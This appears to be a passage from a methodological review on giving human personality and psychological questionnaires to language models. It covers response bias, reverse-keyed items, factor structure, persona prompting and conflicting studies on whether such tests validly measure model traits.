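
In *Machine Psychology*, Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023) defend applying psychological terms to language models because these terms help explain behavior. They argue that such terms can be useful for models just as it is useful to say that a person believes something or is anxious, even when we can't point to a particular set of neurons. They call these explanations "thick descriptions", in contrast to "thin" ones that refer only to a network's internal representations.

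Under a functional definition, a system tracks beliefs if it does what a belief-tracker does in a wide range of situations, even if its mechanism is different. Kosinski compares this to flight, since insects, birds and mammals evolved wings independently. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, describe three levels of analysis from the neuroscientist David Marr: the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses, and the physical material that carries it out. A model can satisfy a functional definition at the first level even if it differs from people at the other two.

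The functional argument is a good answer to anyone who rejects human constructs merely because models are made differently, but its supporters have to do a lot of empirical work. Hagendorff and colleagues want researchers to state in advance how a model should behave if it has the construct and how it should behave if it doesn't, and to use controls that rule out other explanations. They also expect a construct to help predict how a model will behave in new conditions. If success on a false-belief task predicts nothing beyond similar tasks, the functional case for theory of mind is weak.

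Keller and Eisenmann discuss the suggestion that models may have a theory of mind that appears differently because they perceive the world differently from people. This is possible, but it would make human tests harder to use, since a model could fail one because its theory of mind takes an unfamiliar form. Researchers would need an independent way to recognize that form.

The functional argument is also more convincing for capability tests than for propensity tests. In PsyPost's *Stanford scientist discovers that AI has developed an uncanny human-like ability* (2025), Kosinski argues that human language reflects reasoning, personality and emotion, so a model that predicts it has to model those processes too. If he is right, a system that models belief-tracking well enough to work out where Sally will look is, in the functional sense, tracking Sally's beliefs. But even then, a system that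 can continue an anxious person's diary need not be anxious, just as a novelist need not share her characters' fears. Before calling the model anxious, we would want to see something like anxiety in its own behavior.

Hagendorff and colleagues are cautious about questionnaires and prefer experiments. They regard a self-report score as a property of a model under a particular prompt, not of the model in general.

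### Useful scores without a shared trait

A test can be useful even if nobody knows what it measures. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) gave seven psychological instruments to nine models, five times each in Chinese and in English. The results were consistent enough to identify which model had produced them. The paper warns against treating these patterns as internal psychological states. A developer could still use such a profile to notice that an update had changed a model's answers, without deciding whether the model has a personality.

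Moritz Hardt makes a related defense of AI benchmarks, arguing that they have driven progress by ranking models reliably. Sühr and colleagues agree that the rankings are stable, but only among models trained on the same data. When researchers rebuilt two well-known image-recognition tests, the models' accuracy changed considerably but their order stayed much the same. People and language models have not learned from the same data, so a model that beats people on one task may lose to them on another that looks similar.

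A test's usefulness can therefore justify using it to identify models, and sometimes to rank them. But usefulness isn't enough to claim that a model is more neurotic than the average person, because the score would have to mean the same thing for the model and for people.

### Who counts as a respondent?

Researchers can't estimate factor loadings for language models until they decide what will take the place of people. Borsboom, Kievit and colleagues (2009), in *The Two Disciplines of Scientific Psychology*, illustrate the reason with the claim that genes account for 80% of the differences in people's height. The claim describes variation across a population, not how much of any one person's height genes produced. If an epidemic left only one survivor, that person would still have a height, but its heritability would no longer exist because there would be no differences to explain. Correlations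 between people, and the factor loadings calculated from them, also depend on differences between people.

*Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) notes that even defining the population of respondents is difficult for language models. Researchers have tried treating models, runs and personas as the respondents, and the research question differs with each choice.

Different models are the most natural counterpart to different people. *Machine individuality* (Kriegmair and Wulff, 2026) analyzed 74.9 million ratings that ten models gave to more than 100,000 words, on 14 kinds of scale. It separated each model's reactions to particular words from the reactions that all the models shared, the model's general tendency to rate high or low, and random noise. Each model had its own coherent pattern of reactions, so models have individual differences that response bias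 can't explain, although this doesn't show that the differences follow the Big Five.

A good sample of models is hard to find. Sühr and colleagues mention a public leaderboard with about 4,500 models, but many of them are based on a few pre-trained ones, so they are not 4,500 independent respondents.

In Kosinski's study, models' scores on two types of false-belief task correlated at .98. He suggests that a single factor, such as the ability to detect false beliefs, drives both. But the study included only eleven models, six of them from the GPT-3 family, and he reports overall scores above zero for just four. Anything that improves as models become larger and better trained could produce the same correlation. Sühr and colleagues raise this problem for benchmarks in general, where the common factor may be the amount of computation used in training.

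Sühr and colleagues gave GPT-4 the BFI-2, a personality questionnaire, a hundred times with settings that allowed some randomness, and treated each run as a respondent. The item "Is inventive, finds clever ways to do things" had a loading of .60 on Open-Mindedness in a human sample but only .25 across the runs. The trait therefore accounted for about 36% of the variation in people's answers to the item and 6% of the variation in GPT-4's. They had to leave out another 18 of the 60 items because GPT-4 gave the same answer every time.

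In *A comparative study of large language models and human personality traits*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead treat repeated runs as retests of a single individual. They found that models' scores varied more than people's, and they propose that models have a "distributed" personality that depends on the input. The same hundred questionnaires could represent a hundred respondents or one respondent tested a hundred times, and we can't tell which from the data.

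**Personas** are descriptions of people that a model is told to imitate. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) explains that when personas are used, validity depends on how faithfully the model plays its roles. *Natural Language Processing Psychometrics* (2026) used personas to collect answers about life satisfaction, depression, anxiety and stress, but cautions that models should not be treated as human participants. If the personas' answers reproduce the human factor structure, this shows that the model can portray differences between people, not whether it has the traits itself.

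### Differences between people and changes within one person

Even in humans, a pattern across people may not hold within any one person. Borsboom, Kievit and colleagues imagine that coffee makes everyone who drinks it more neurotic, but that heavy coffee drinkers are on average less neurotic than other people. A survey would then correctly find a negative relationship between coffee and neuroticism, while an experiment on any one person would correctly find a positive one.

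In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003) apply this distinction to test scores. Suppose a measurement model gives people at John's level of intelligence a .70 probability of answering a question correctly. This could mean that John himself would succeed 70% of the time, or that 70% of people at his level always succeed and the other 30% always fail. Standard test data fit both readings equally well. Borsboom and colleagues conclude that the usual models describe differences between people, and that we can learn almost nothing from them about what happens inside one person.

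Naftali Weinberger objected in 2015 that a latent trait can be a cause only if it acts within the individual. In his reply, *What is causal about individual differences?* (2015), Borsboom acknowledges that the argument makes clear how strong the assumptions behind such causal claims are.

The distinction seems to matter in practice. *DTVEM-RE* (2026) describes a study of 40 outpatients with anxiety or depression, in which the relationships between a person's symptoms over time differed substantially from the group pattern.

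The hundred runs of GPT-4 resemble one person answering the same questionnaire a hundred times, and there is no reason to expect the Big Five structure in that person's answers either. The low loading shows that the human structure does not describe variation between GPT-4's runs, but finding out whether the item distinguishes one model from another would take a sample of many models. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that treating runs as a population is disputable, and they also cite earlier work with personas that found no invariance.

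To find out which reading is right for John, we would have to ask him the same question many times and erase his memory after each answer. Researchers can do this with a language model by starting a new conversation each time. Kosinski generated 1,000 completions of each prompt in one of his tasks. In one version of the story, ChatGPT-4 gave the correct answer 88.5% of the time and the wrong one 11.5% of the time, so in this case the probability belonged to a single respondent. Researchers could repeat this with many models to check whether the structure within each model matches the structure across them, which they cannot do with people.

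Personas have the opposite problem, because they tend to leave out variation within a person. According to *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026), stable differences between people typically account for only 20% to 40% of the variation in behavior related to the Big Five. *Personas Are Not People* (2026) cites an analysis of Reddit posts in which 72% to 74% of the variation was within persons and models playing personas failed to follow changes in context. A set of personas could therefore reproduce the differences between people on a questionnaire and still miss most of the variation in each person's behavior across situations.

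## Questionnaires answered by models as themselves

Researchers studying a model itself, rather than the personas it can play, have usually given it a questionnaire without assigning it a character and treated its answers as a self-report.

Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables*, tested whether such answers have the same structure as people's answers. They gave two questionnaires to 365 people in the United Kingdom and to three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. Each model completed both about 400 times, and the researchers treated these runs as a sample of respondents, which is disputable. The HEXACO-60 questionnaire measures six traits, including Honesty-Humility, with ten items each. The Dark Side of Humanity Scale covers psychopathy, entitlement and cruelty.

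A study of average scores could have reported that GPT-3.5 Turbo scored higher than people on Sadistic Cruelty and Entitlement Rage. Among GPT-4's runs, the dark traits correlated negatively with Honesty-Humility (−.22 to −.24). The correlations in people were also negative, though mostly stronger (−.33 to −.57), so the GPT-4 result could have been taken as evidence that the questionnaires work for that model. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the same correlations were about +.41, so runs with higher Honesty-Humility scores also tended to have higher dark-trait scores.

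Factor analysis, however, did not recover the intended traits from the models' answers. GPT-4 Turbo answered some items identically in every run, which made the analysis impossible. The other two models' answers to the dark-trait items shared too little variance to suggest a common factor. On HEXACO-60, the six-trait model produced impossible correlations above 1 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and no solution for GPT-4. It also fit the human answers poorly (CFI = .75). When Peereboom and colleagues let the data determine the factors, people's answers still grouped mostly by trait, but the first factor in both GPT models consisted almost entirely of reverse-keyed items from different traits.

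The items in this factor have little in common except that they are all reverse-keyed. Agreeing with "I would be quite bored by a visit to an art gallery" counts against Openness, and agreeing with "People sometimes tell me that I am too critical of others" counts against Agreeableness. If a model tends to agree more in some runs than in others, whatever the statement, those runs will score lower on both items once the ratings are reversed. We would expect this tendency to produce a factor made of reverse-keyed items.

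Münker (2025), in *Fingerprinting LLMs through Survey Item Factor Correlation*, also used repeated runs, giving six open-weight models a 32-item questionnaire 1,000 times each. The questionnaire covers four styles of humor, such as joking to cope with stress or to put others down. Münker compared the correlations between items with those from 1,071 people, using a similarity scale where 1 means an identical pattern and 0 means no relation. Random subsamples of 100 people averaged .82 with one another. The models' similarity to the full human sample ranged from −.07 to .16, and no model's answers grouped into the four styles.

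The design of this study explains much of the gap. Münker presented each item separately and showed the model only its five previous answers. When he removed even those, the model drew every answer independently, so items could correlate only by chance, and the similarity of the best-matching model fell from .16 to .004. People's answers correlate because the same person, with the same sense of humor, answers all 32 items. Repeated runs of one model don't differ in this way unless something earlier in the conversation makes them differ. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, by Hsu, Chou and Chen, reports that models given a real person's answers to one scale reproduce, and even exaggerate, the human correlations with other scales. Münker's result therefore shows that a model doesn't carry a humor style from one answer to the next by default, but not whether different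 models have different styles.

### Separating trait from response bias

To study differences between models, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) tested 56 of them in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, treating each as one respondent. Forty-six were open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and ten were proprietary models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and xAI. All 56 had received the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

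The models answered 29 instruments, Meyer and colleagues' term for any scale or task that measures a single trait. Five were the Big Five scales of the IPIP-NEO-300, a 300-item personality questionnaire that 20,993 people had completed. The other 24 concerned willingness to take risks, and 1,507 people had completed them in an earlier study. In the main version of the experiment, the models received each item in a new conversation and had to reply with one of the permitted options.

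Meyer and colleagues wanted to separate the trait from *response bias*, a tendency to favor one end of the scale, or one labeled option, whatever the item says. They assumed that every answer combines the respondent's trait level, her bias and some noise. On a scale from 1 to 5, whose midpoint is 3, the average raw answers should be

forward-keyed items: trait + bias

reverse-keyed items: (6 − trait) + bias.

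A higher trait level raises the first average and lowers the second, while a positive bias raises both. If *F* and *R* are a respondent's two averages before any flipping, we can therefore estimate the two quantities separately:

trait = 3 + (*F* − *R*) / 2

bias = (*F* + *R*) / 2 − 3.

Two invented respondents each average 4.2 on forward-keyed neuroticism items such as "I worry about things". The first averages 2.0 on reverse-keyed items such as "I keep my cool". Her estimated trait level is 3 + (4.2 − 2.0) / 2 = 4.1, and her bias toward agreeing is (4.2 + 2.0) / 2 − 3 = 0.1, so her answers are consistent and indicate high neuroticism. The second averages 4.0 on the reverse-keyed items, claiming both to worry and to keep cool. This respondent's estimated trait level is 3.1, close to the midpoint, and the bias is 1.1. A questionnaire with only forward-keyed items would have given both respondents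 a score of 4.2.

The same reasoning works for a whole group. When respondents differ mainly in the trait, those with a high *F* have a low *R*, and the correlation *r* between the two averages is negative. When they differ mainly in bias, *F* and *R* rise and fall together, and *r* is positive. If trait and bias are independent and each average covers enough items for the noise to cancel out, *F* and *R* both have a variance of var(trait) + var(bias), and their covariance is var(bias) − var(trait). This gives

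*r* = [var(bias) − var(trait)] / [var(bias) + var(trait)].

Adding 1 to both sides and halving gives the share of the variance that comes from bias:

bias share = var(bias) / [var(bias) + var(trait)] = (1 + *r*) / 2.

For neuroticism, *r* was −.82 in people and +.68 in models, so the bias share was (1 − .82) / 2 = 9% in people and (1 + .68) / 2 = 84% in models. Across the Big Five, the share ranged from 9% to 16% in people and from 81% to 90% in models. Ranking these models by neuroticism would mostly order them by how far they lean towards one end of the scale.

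Five of the 56 models answered all 300 items with the same number. Without them, the correlations fell to between .55 and .74, which still implies bias shares of about 78% to 87%. Many reverse-keyed items contain a "not", and models often misread negated sentences, but leaving those items out hardly changed the correlations.

Some models favored high numbers and others low ones, and each model's lean was fairly stable within a questionnaire. This counts against a popular explanation, that training has made chatbots eager to agree, because such training should push most of them in one direction. Trying to look good doesn't explain the bias either. A respondent who wants to look calm will deny worrying and claim to keep cool, which moves *F* and *R* apart, so the formulas count the flattery as part of the trait rather than the bias. Meyer and colleagues leave the cause of the bias open.

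### Larger and proprietary models

Among the open-weight models, bias fell only slightly as parameter count rose, with correlations from −.14 to −.25, none statistically significant. The proprietary models, which included versions of Claude Opus and GPT-5.4, were less biased, significantly so for Agreeableness and Neuroticism. The correlation between their forward and reverse averages was still positive, though weaker than in the open-weight models.

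How far the models remain from people depends on the comparison. The typical proprietary model was about as biased as the typical person on Agreeableness and Conscientiousness, and about twice as biased on Openness and Extraversion. Meyer and colleagues also compared models with an average person, defined by people's mean answers to each set of items. Across the instruments with items of both kinds, the average absolute bias was .09 for this average person, .23 for the proprietary models and .48 for the open-weight ones. The researchers argue that averaging removes the noise from the human answers. But it also cancels out individuals' opposite biases, so the second comparison makes people look less biased than most of them are.

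The first comparison is fairer, and it shows no difference between the best models and people on two of the five traits. These results are descriptive because there are only ten proprietary models. Newer models are already in use, so the 81% to 90% range is best read as a finding about a panel of mostly small open-weight models. Half had about 7.5 billion parameters or fewer.

### High reliability without a trait

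Researchers often cite a high Cronbach's alpha as evidence that a questionnaire works for language models. Response bias can produce one on its own.

Suppose twelve items measure the same trait, but the respondents differ only in bias, and any two raw answers correlate at .5. If all twelve items are forward-keyed, the average correlation is .5 and alpha is .92. Now suppose the same respondents answer a version with six of the items reworded to be reverse-keyed. After the scorer flips the answers to those six, the 30 pairs of items with the same keying still correlate at .5, but the 36 mixed pairs correlate at −.5. The average falls to about −.05, and alpha becomes negative.

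The models' results followed this pattern closely. Across the 29 instruments, the share of reverse-keyed items correlated at −.95 with the average correlation between items. On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, the average inter-item correlation was .61 and alpha was between .85 and .96, which most psychologists would consider good. On balanced instruments, the average correlation was near zero. In people, consistency also declined as instruments became more balanced, but much less (−.41), and it stayed well above zero on balanced instruments. People were less consistent than models on the unbalanced instruments.

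Meyer and colleagues repeated the test in ten versions, which included letting models see their earlier answers, reading the probability of each option instead of the chosen answer, and reversing the order of the options. The correlation stayed between −.83 and −.95. Reversing the options for every item can't be expected to separate trait from bias, because forward- and reverse-keyed items change together. Meyer and colleagues suggest reversing the options for only half the items, which would be much easier than writing new statements, but they haven't tested it.

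Observing choices instead of asking for self-descriptions does not avoid the problem. In one kind of task, the respondent chooses between gamble A and gamble B. Someone who likes risk should choose whichever is riskier, but a respondent that prefers the letter B will choose B every time, and will look bold when B is the riskier gamble and cautious when A is. These tasks fitted the same gradient as the questionnaires, and on one of them alpha fell to −.52. Bias was also larger on the risk instruments as a whole than on the personality scales (.51 against .30), perhaps because training data contain more discussion of personality tests.

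The evidence from the tasks is somewhat weaker than the evidence from the questionnaires. There were only a few tasks, and in one, where respondents choose between gambles with stated odds, the position of the risky option varied with whether the gamble involved gains or losses. People often avoid risk when they stand to gain and seek it when they stand to lose. A model that had learned this pattern would have a good reason to switch between the options, but the analysis would record it as inconsistent.

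### Could the models simply be alike?

The bias share is a ratio, so it can be high for different reasons. It is about 85% if the standard deviation is 0.6 for the models' trait levels and 1.4 for their biases, but also if the standard deviations are 0.25 and 0.6. In the first case, the models differ a great deal in the trait but even more in bias, whereas in the second they hardly differ in the trait.

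The individual estimates point towards the second case. Meyer and colleagues plotted each respondent's trait level against its bias. People varied mainly in trait level, with biases clustered near zero, while the models varied mainly in bias, with trait levels clustered near the midpoint on all five traits.

But models can have a trait even if they hardly differ in it. If a hundred people were all extremely calm to the same degree, the variance in their neuroticism would be zero, and any small differences in bias would give a bias share of 100%, even though all of them were calm. The same could be true of assistants, since their developers train them towards much the same helpful, even-tempered character.

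Meyer and colleagues' data also provide some evidence on whether the models share a personality. If training had made them all calm and agreeable, their estimates should cluster well below the midpoint for Neuroticism and well above it for Agreeableness. Instead they cluster near the midpoint on every trait, which means that the models gave roughly the same rating to a statement and to its opposite. Models with moderate traits would also do this, but it would be a coincidence for them to be moderate on all five traits. A strong shared personality is therefore unlikely for the panel as a whole.

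The more advanced models' answers may still reflect more than a general lean towards high or low numbers. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* found that most of the nine commercial models it tested scored high on agreeableness, conscientiousness and emotional stability, and low on social dominance and sadistic impulses. Peereboom and colleagues' three GPT models also scored above people on agreeableness and openness. Neither study separated trait from bias as Meyer and colleagues did, but a general lean doesn't easily produce high scores on every desirable trait and low scores on every undesirable one. A profile that all models share would add nothing to the differences between them, so it can't be detected by measuring how much of those differences is due to bias.

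The low consistency on balanced instruments doesn't settle the question either, because correlations between items would also disappear if all the models had the same trait level. And even a near-zero correlation can matter in a long questionnaire. With 60 items, an average correlation of .05 gives an alpha of about .76.

There is also evidence that models differ in ways unrelated to response bias. In Kriegmair and Wulff's study of word ratings, each model's particular reactions to particular words made up 16.9% of the variance on average, ranging from 4.8% for how pleasant a word is to 34.0% for how masculine or feminine it is. The study used so many words that it was far more likely to find such differences than a 60-item scale would have been. Nobody has yet shown that these differences predict anything a model does outside the rating task.

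Meyer and colleagues warn against concluding that language models have no dispositions. Many of their items, such as "I like to go to parties", are written for someone with a body and a social life, and a better-suited test might find stable differences. Their results still undermine published comparisons between models that rest on unbalanced questionnaires, because choosing items with the right keying can often make a model look neurotic or calm.

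### A component linked to inner experience

*The Pinocchio Dimension* (Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment but reaches a different conclusion. The researchers gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models, including many of the leading commercial ones, and looked for the dimension that best describes the differences between them.

They first ran a factor analysis of each questionnaire and scored every model on its main factor, which gave 45 scores per model. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variance. The first component accounted for 47.1% of the variance and the second for only 12.0%. The models' scores on questionnaires about subjects as different as anxiety, mindfulness, moral values and mental imagery therefore shared much of their variance.

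Plisiecki and colleagues interpret this component as a model's readiness to present itself as having inner experiences, and name it after Pinocchio, the puppet who wanted to be a real boy. They don't claim that high-scoring models feel anything. One argument for their interpretation is that disagreement between models fell by about 61% when they asked the models to answer as a typical human would. It fell especially sharply on items such as "I can close my eyes and easily picture a scene that I have experienced", where the variance was 13.5 times as large when models answered as themselves. This drop is what we would expect if models disagree mainly about whether such statements apply to them, since the statements clearly apply to a typical human.

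However, some of the items with the highest ratios have little to do with inner experience. The ratio was 15.7 for "Is persistent, works until the task is finished" and 12.6 for "How I dress is important to me." Items with higher ratios tended to lose more of their loading on the main factor when models simulated a human, but the correlation was weak (−.22).

Plisiecki and colleagues also had three psychology students rate 300 of the items without seeing the models' answers. Among other things, the students judged how far each item concerned the respondent's inner life and how favorably agreeing would portray her. Together, the two ratings accounted for 22.1% of the variation in how items related to the component. This supports a link with inner experience, but most of the variation remains unexplained, and part of the 22.1% comes from social desirability. Eight of the ten items with the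 strongest positive correlations with the component describe a weakness or difficulty, such as "When I'm upset, my emotions feel overwhelming". A model may reject this statement because it treats feelings as inapplicable to itself, or because the statement is unflattering, and other experiments have found that models tend to give answers that make them look good.

A model's position on the component also depends heavily on the prompt. In another condition, Plisiecki and colleagues reminded the models that they were language models and asked them to answer from whatever in their own functioning came closest to the human experience. On a related score that gave more weight to the high-ratio items, the models ranked only partly in the same order as under the original prompt (a correlation of .48). On the component itself, the models had spanned about 19 units under the original prompt. Under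 the new one, Gemini 2.5 Pro moved up by 12 units and GPT-4o moved down by almost as much. Two closely related models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Pro, also differed by nearly 12 units, which suggests to Plisiecki and colleagues that the later stages of training have a large influence.

### Response bias or denial of experience?

Meyer and colleagues attribute most of the differences between models to the response scale, while Plisiecki and colleagues attribute the largest part to what the items are about. The two accounts overlap more than they seem to, because an effect of the response scale could look like an effect of item content in the data, and vice versa.

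A model trained to say that it has no feelings might disagree with both "I worry about things" and "I feel comfortable with myself". Both of its averages would then be low, so Meyer and colleagues' formulas would give it a middling trait level and a strong negative bias. But the model would be responding to the content of the items, because it would be rejecting their shared assumption that the respondent has feelings. A model that readily claims human experiences could agree with both statements and appear to have a positive bias. Differences in how readily models claim such experiences would also explain why both positive and negative biases appear.

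The study of nine commercial models offers some support for this possibility. It let models leave items unanswered, and they gave no valid answer to 13.3% of them. The rate was 27% for emotional stability but less than 3.4% for social dominance and sadistic impulses, where the items call more for judgments than for self-description. The models in Meyer and colleagues' study had to choose a number, and a model that can't say a question doesn't apply may fall back on one part of the scale.

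The opposite confusion could affect the first component. If a general lean dominates the main factor of each questionnaire, as the reverse-keyed factor in Peereboom and colleagues' data suggests it might, we should expect a single component to run through all 45 questionnaires. For example, a model that agrees with nearly everything will also agree that it has vivid mental images.

The negative end of the component raises the same suspicion. Plisiecki and colleagues describe it as reacting to events rather than experiencing them. But seven of the ten most negative items come from one questionnaire, the BIS/BAS scales, and they include "Criticism or scolding hurts me quite a bit", which sounds like a felt experience. The published version numbers the options from 1 for "very true for me" to 4 for "very false for me", the opposite of the usual order. If the models received it in that form,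 those that tend to agree would have chosen high numbers on most questionnaires and low numbers on this one. The BIS/BAS items would then end up at the negative end regardless of their content.

In response to the general charge of agreement bias, Plisiecki and colleagues say that high-scoring models stand out mainly on items with high variance ratios, not on all items. This evidence is relevant, but those are by definition items on which models disagree a lot when answering as themselves. On an item such as "Should people always respect the law?", models may share a settled answer, so a general bias toward agreeing with items would have little effect.

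Neither account easily explains all the results. Choosing gamble B over gamble A involves no claim to an inner life, so the bias in the risk tasks must have a source other than denial of experience. The bias shares on the personality scales also don't follow item content. Neuroticism items mostly concern feelings and Conscientiousness items mostly concern behavior, but their bias shares were nearly the same, at 84% and 82%. If denial of experience were the main cause, we would expect a larger difference.

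The link with social desirability is also hard to explain as bias. Meyer and colleagues found little trait variance, even though their analysis counts flattering answers as trait. The results may differ because Plisiecki and colleagues tested mostly large commercial systems, while Meyer and colleagues tested mainly smaller ones. As models improve and simple response bias declines, differences in how they have learned to describe themselves may account for more of the remaining variation in their answers.

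A balanced set of items could distinguish a simple response bias from a denial of having experiences if it varied keying and content independently. Half of the pairs of opposite statements would describe feelings ("I often feel anxious" and "I often feel calm") and half would describe observable habits ("I reply at length" and "I keep my replies short"). A model with a simple response bias should agree with both statements in a pair, or reject both, whether the pair describes feelings or habits. A model that denies having experiences should reject both statements in a feelings pair but agree with only one in a habits pair. Researchers could also check its answers about reply length against its actual replies.

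## Questionnaires answered by models playing many people

A model's answers often vary little when it answers repeatedly as itself, so many researchers use persona prompting. They put a short description of a person before each question, ask the model to answer as that person would, and repeat this with dozens or hundreds of descriptions. They then count each persona as one respondent and analyze the answers as if they came from a human sample.

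Some descriptions give everyday details, such as "I like to remodel homes". Others list a real person's age, education and job, or that person's answers to a different questionnaire. The type of description greatly affects the results.

### Consistent answers from 1,250 simulated respondents

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, made the strongest case that personality tests can work on models. They tested 18 models from the PaLM, Llama 2, Mistral, Mixtral and GPT families. For each model, they combined 50 everyday descriptions of characters with five ways of introducing a question and five ways of presenting the answer options. This gave 1,250 simulated respondents per model, but only 50 different characters. Each respondent took two Big Five questionnaires, the 300-item IPIP-NEO and the 44-item Big Five Inventory (BFI), and 11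 scales on related subjects such as aggression and creativity. The model saw one item at a time, so any consistency between its answers had to come from what the prompts had in common.

The best models answered related items very consistently. Cronbach's alpha on the five IPIP-NEO domains was .95 to .98 for Flan-PaLM 540B, a version of PaLM trained further to follow instructions, and .95 to .97 for GPT-4o. It ranged from −.55 to .67 for PaLM 62B, which had no such training. Because the IPIP-NEO mixes forward- and reverse-keyed items, a tendency to choose high or low numbers can't easily explain the high values.

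Serapio-García and colleagues then checked *convergent validity*, the agreement between two tests of the same trait. IPIP-NEO and BFI scores correlated at .90 on average for both Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o, and at about zero for the Llama 2 models without instruction training. For *discriminant validity*, they required these correlations to exceed those between different traits by at least .40 on average. The difference was .51 for Flan-PaLM 540B and .48 for GPT-4o. Scores also correlated with the related scales roughly as theory predicts. For example, Conscientiousness correlated .74 with valuing achievement among Flan-PaLM 540B's personas.

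The 2025 journal version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, limits the conclusion to "some LLMs under specific prompting configurations". For those models, the results rule out random answering. They are weaker evidence of validity in the usual sense, because the related scales were also questionnaires filled in by the same personas. The researchers also counted a correlation as a success if it matched or exceeded the human one, so an exaggerated link between two traits also counted. The discriminant results suggest some exaggeration. If scores for the same trait correlate at .90 and the gap is .51, scores for different traits correlate at about .39 on average, ignoring sign.

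Serapio-García and colleagues left factor analysis out of their main tests, partly because 50 characters repeated 25 times are not a random sample of individuals. In an exploratory analysis, over 72% of the items loaded on the intended factor for Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o, compared with less than 45% for Llama 2-Chat 7B and Mixtral 8x7B Instruct. Even for GPT-4o, the factor scores matched the ordinary scale scores well for Openness (.90) but poorly for Extraversion (.41).

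### A poor fit to the five-factor model

Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) came to the opposite conclusion in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*. They first gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 a 50-item Big Five questionnaire without any persona and compared the answers with those of about a million people. All three models tended to agree with opposite statements, for example that they were introverted and that they were extraverted. The researchers' measure of this tendency is twice the response bias in Meyer and colleagues' formula. It averaged about zero in people, 0.6 for GPT-4 and 1.5 for the other two models. GPT-4 scored higher than 89% of people, which is unusual but within the human range.

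Each model then answered the BFI-2 as 100 different personas. The table gives the results when the models saw each item in a new conversation. The last three columns show how well three factor models fit the answers, as measured by the CFI (1 is a perfect fit).

| Respondents | Average alpha | One factor per domain | Three narrower traits per domain | All five domains together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
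| People | .87 | .79 | .90 | .71 |
| GPT-4 personas | .90 | .74 | .50 | .53 |
| GPT-3.5 personas | .70 | .51 | .39 | .24 |
| Llama 2 personas | .85 | .47 | .46 | .29 |

The human figure in the last column comes from the 50-item questionnaire, so the comparison is approximate. The fit for the human data was also below the .95 that Sühr and colleagues considered acceptable. Still, GPT-4's personas had a slightly higher alpha than people and a clearly worse five-domain fit. Dividing each domain into its three narrower traits improved the fit for people and worsened it for every model. Sühr and colleagues concluded that alpha can't be used to judge reliability when the factor model behind it doesn't fit.

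A hundred respondents is a small sample for a 60-item questionnaire, and fit indices tend to look worse in such samples. The small sample may explain some of the gap, but it is less likely to explain the models' trouble with the narrower traits.

### Everyday and demographic personas

*Limited ability of LLMs to simulate human psychological behaviours* (Petrov, Serapio-García and Rentfrow, 2024) compared two kinds of persona in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4: 150 everyday descriptions, and 1,000 profiles based mostly on the demographic details of real people who had taken a BBC personality survey.

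When the models played people based on everyday descriptions, alpha reached .70 on all 13 subscales for GPT-4 and on 11 for GPT-3.5. With demographic profiles, it reached .70 on only four subscales for GPT-4 and three for GPT-3.5. GPT-4's answers based on everyday descriptions also had mostly human-like factor loadings, except on Neuroticism, where all but one loading fell below .40. But different traits correlated much more strongly than they do in people. GPT-4's answers based on demographic profiles produced no factor solution.

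GPT-3.5's demographic personas seemed to do better. Two of the three fit indices were almost the same as in the human data (.80 against .81, and .06 in both), but most of the personas' loadings were below .50. When items hardly correlate, a factor model can fit well even though the items measure very little, because there is little correlation for it to reproduce.

Petrov and colleagues accept that demographic facts are only weakly related to personality, so their demographic personas tested whether a model can infer a personality from facts that barely reveal it. This is harder than portraying one.

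### Why the studies disagree

The gap in reliability between the two sides is mostly a matter of test length. Serapio-García and colleagues found an average alpha of about .93 for GPT-3.5, on scales of 60 items. By the formula for alpha, this implies an average correlation between items of about .17. Twelve items with that average correlation would have an alpha of

12 × .17 / (1 + 11 × .17) ≈ .71.

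Sühr and colleagues found a consistency of .70 for GPT-3.5 on the twelve-item scales of the BFI-2. This is almost the same as the other group's result, but one group called the consistency excellent and the other considered it misleading.

The studies also agree more about individual models than their conclusions suggest. GPT-3.5 failed Serapio-García and colleagues' own test of discriminant validity, with a gap of only .28. Their case rests mainly on results from Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o, which neither critical study tested.

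How researchers extracted the answers may also have affected the results. Serapio-García and colleagues compared the probabilities of the permitted options. Sühr and colleagues had the GPT models produce a single token (a word or part of one) and recorded a 3 if it wasn't a valid answer. Petrov and colleagues found that GPT answers beginning with a digit were overwhelmingly 3s, while longer replies often contained ratings that varied more. The single-token method may therefore have hidden some differences between personas.

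Most importantly, the two studies used different criteria. Serapio-García and colleagues mainly tested whether whole-scale scores were consistent and correlated with other scores in the expected direction. Sühr and colleagues tested whether individual items followed the human factor structure. A model with a rough representation of what an agreeable person is like can meet the first criterion without meeting the second. Measurement invariance requires the second, so even Serapio-García and colleagues' best results would not justify comparing a persona's trait level with a person's.

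### Simulating real employees

In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) compared newer models' answers with those of the real people the models were playing. The data came from a survey in which 263 Lithuanian employees answered 68 items on work performance, work engagement and attitudes to organizational change. The researchers asked 37 models to answer as 100 of these employees, based on details such as age, role and sector.

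The models' answers varied about half as much as people's. For the typical model, the standard deviation was .55 of the human value on performance items and .47 on engagement items. The subscales were also less distinct in the models' answers. To measure this, the researchers took the ratio of correlations between items from different subscales to correlations between items from the same subscale, and treated a ratio of .85 or more as a sign that two subscales were not distinct. A third of the pairs reached that threshold in people's answers, compared with two-thirds in the average model's.

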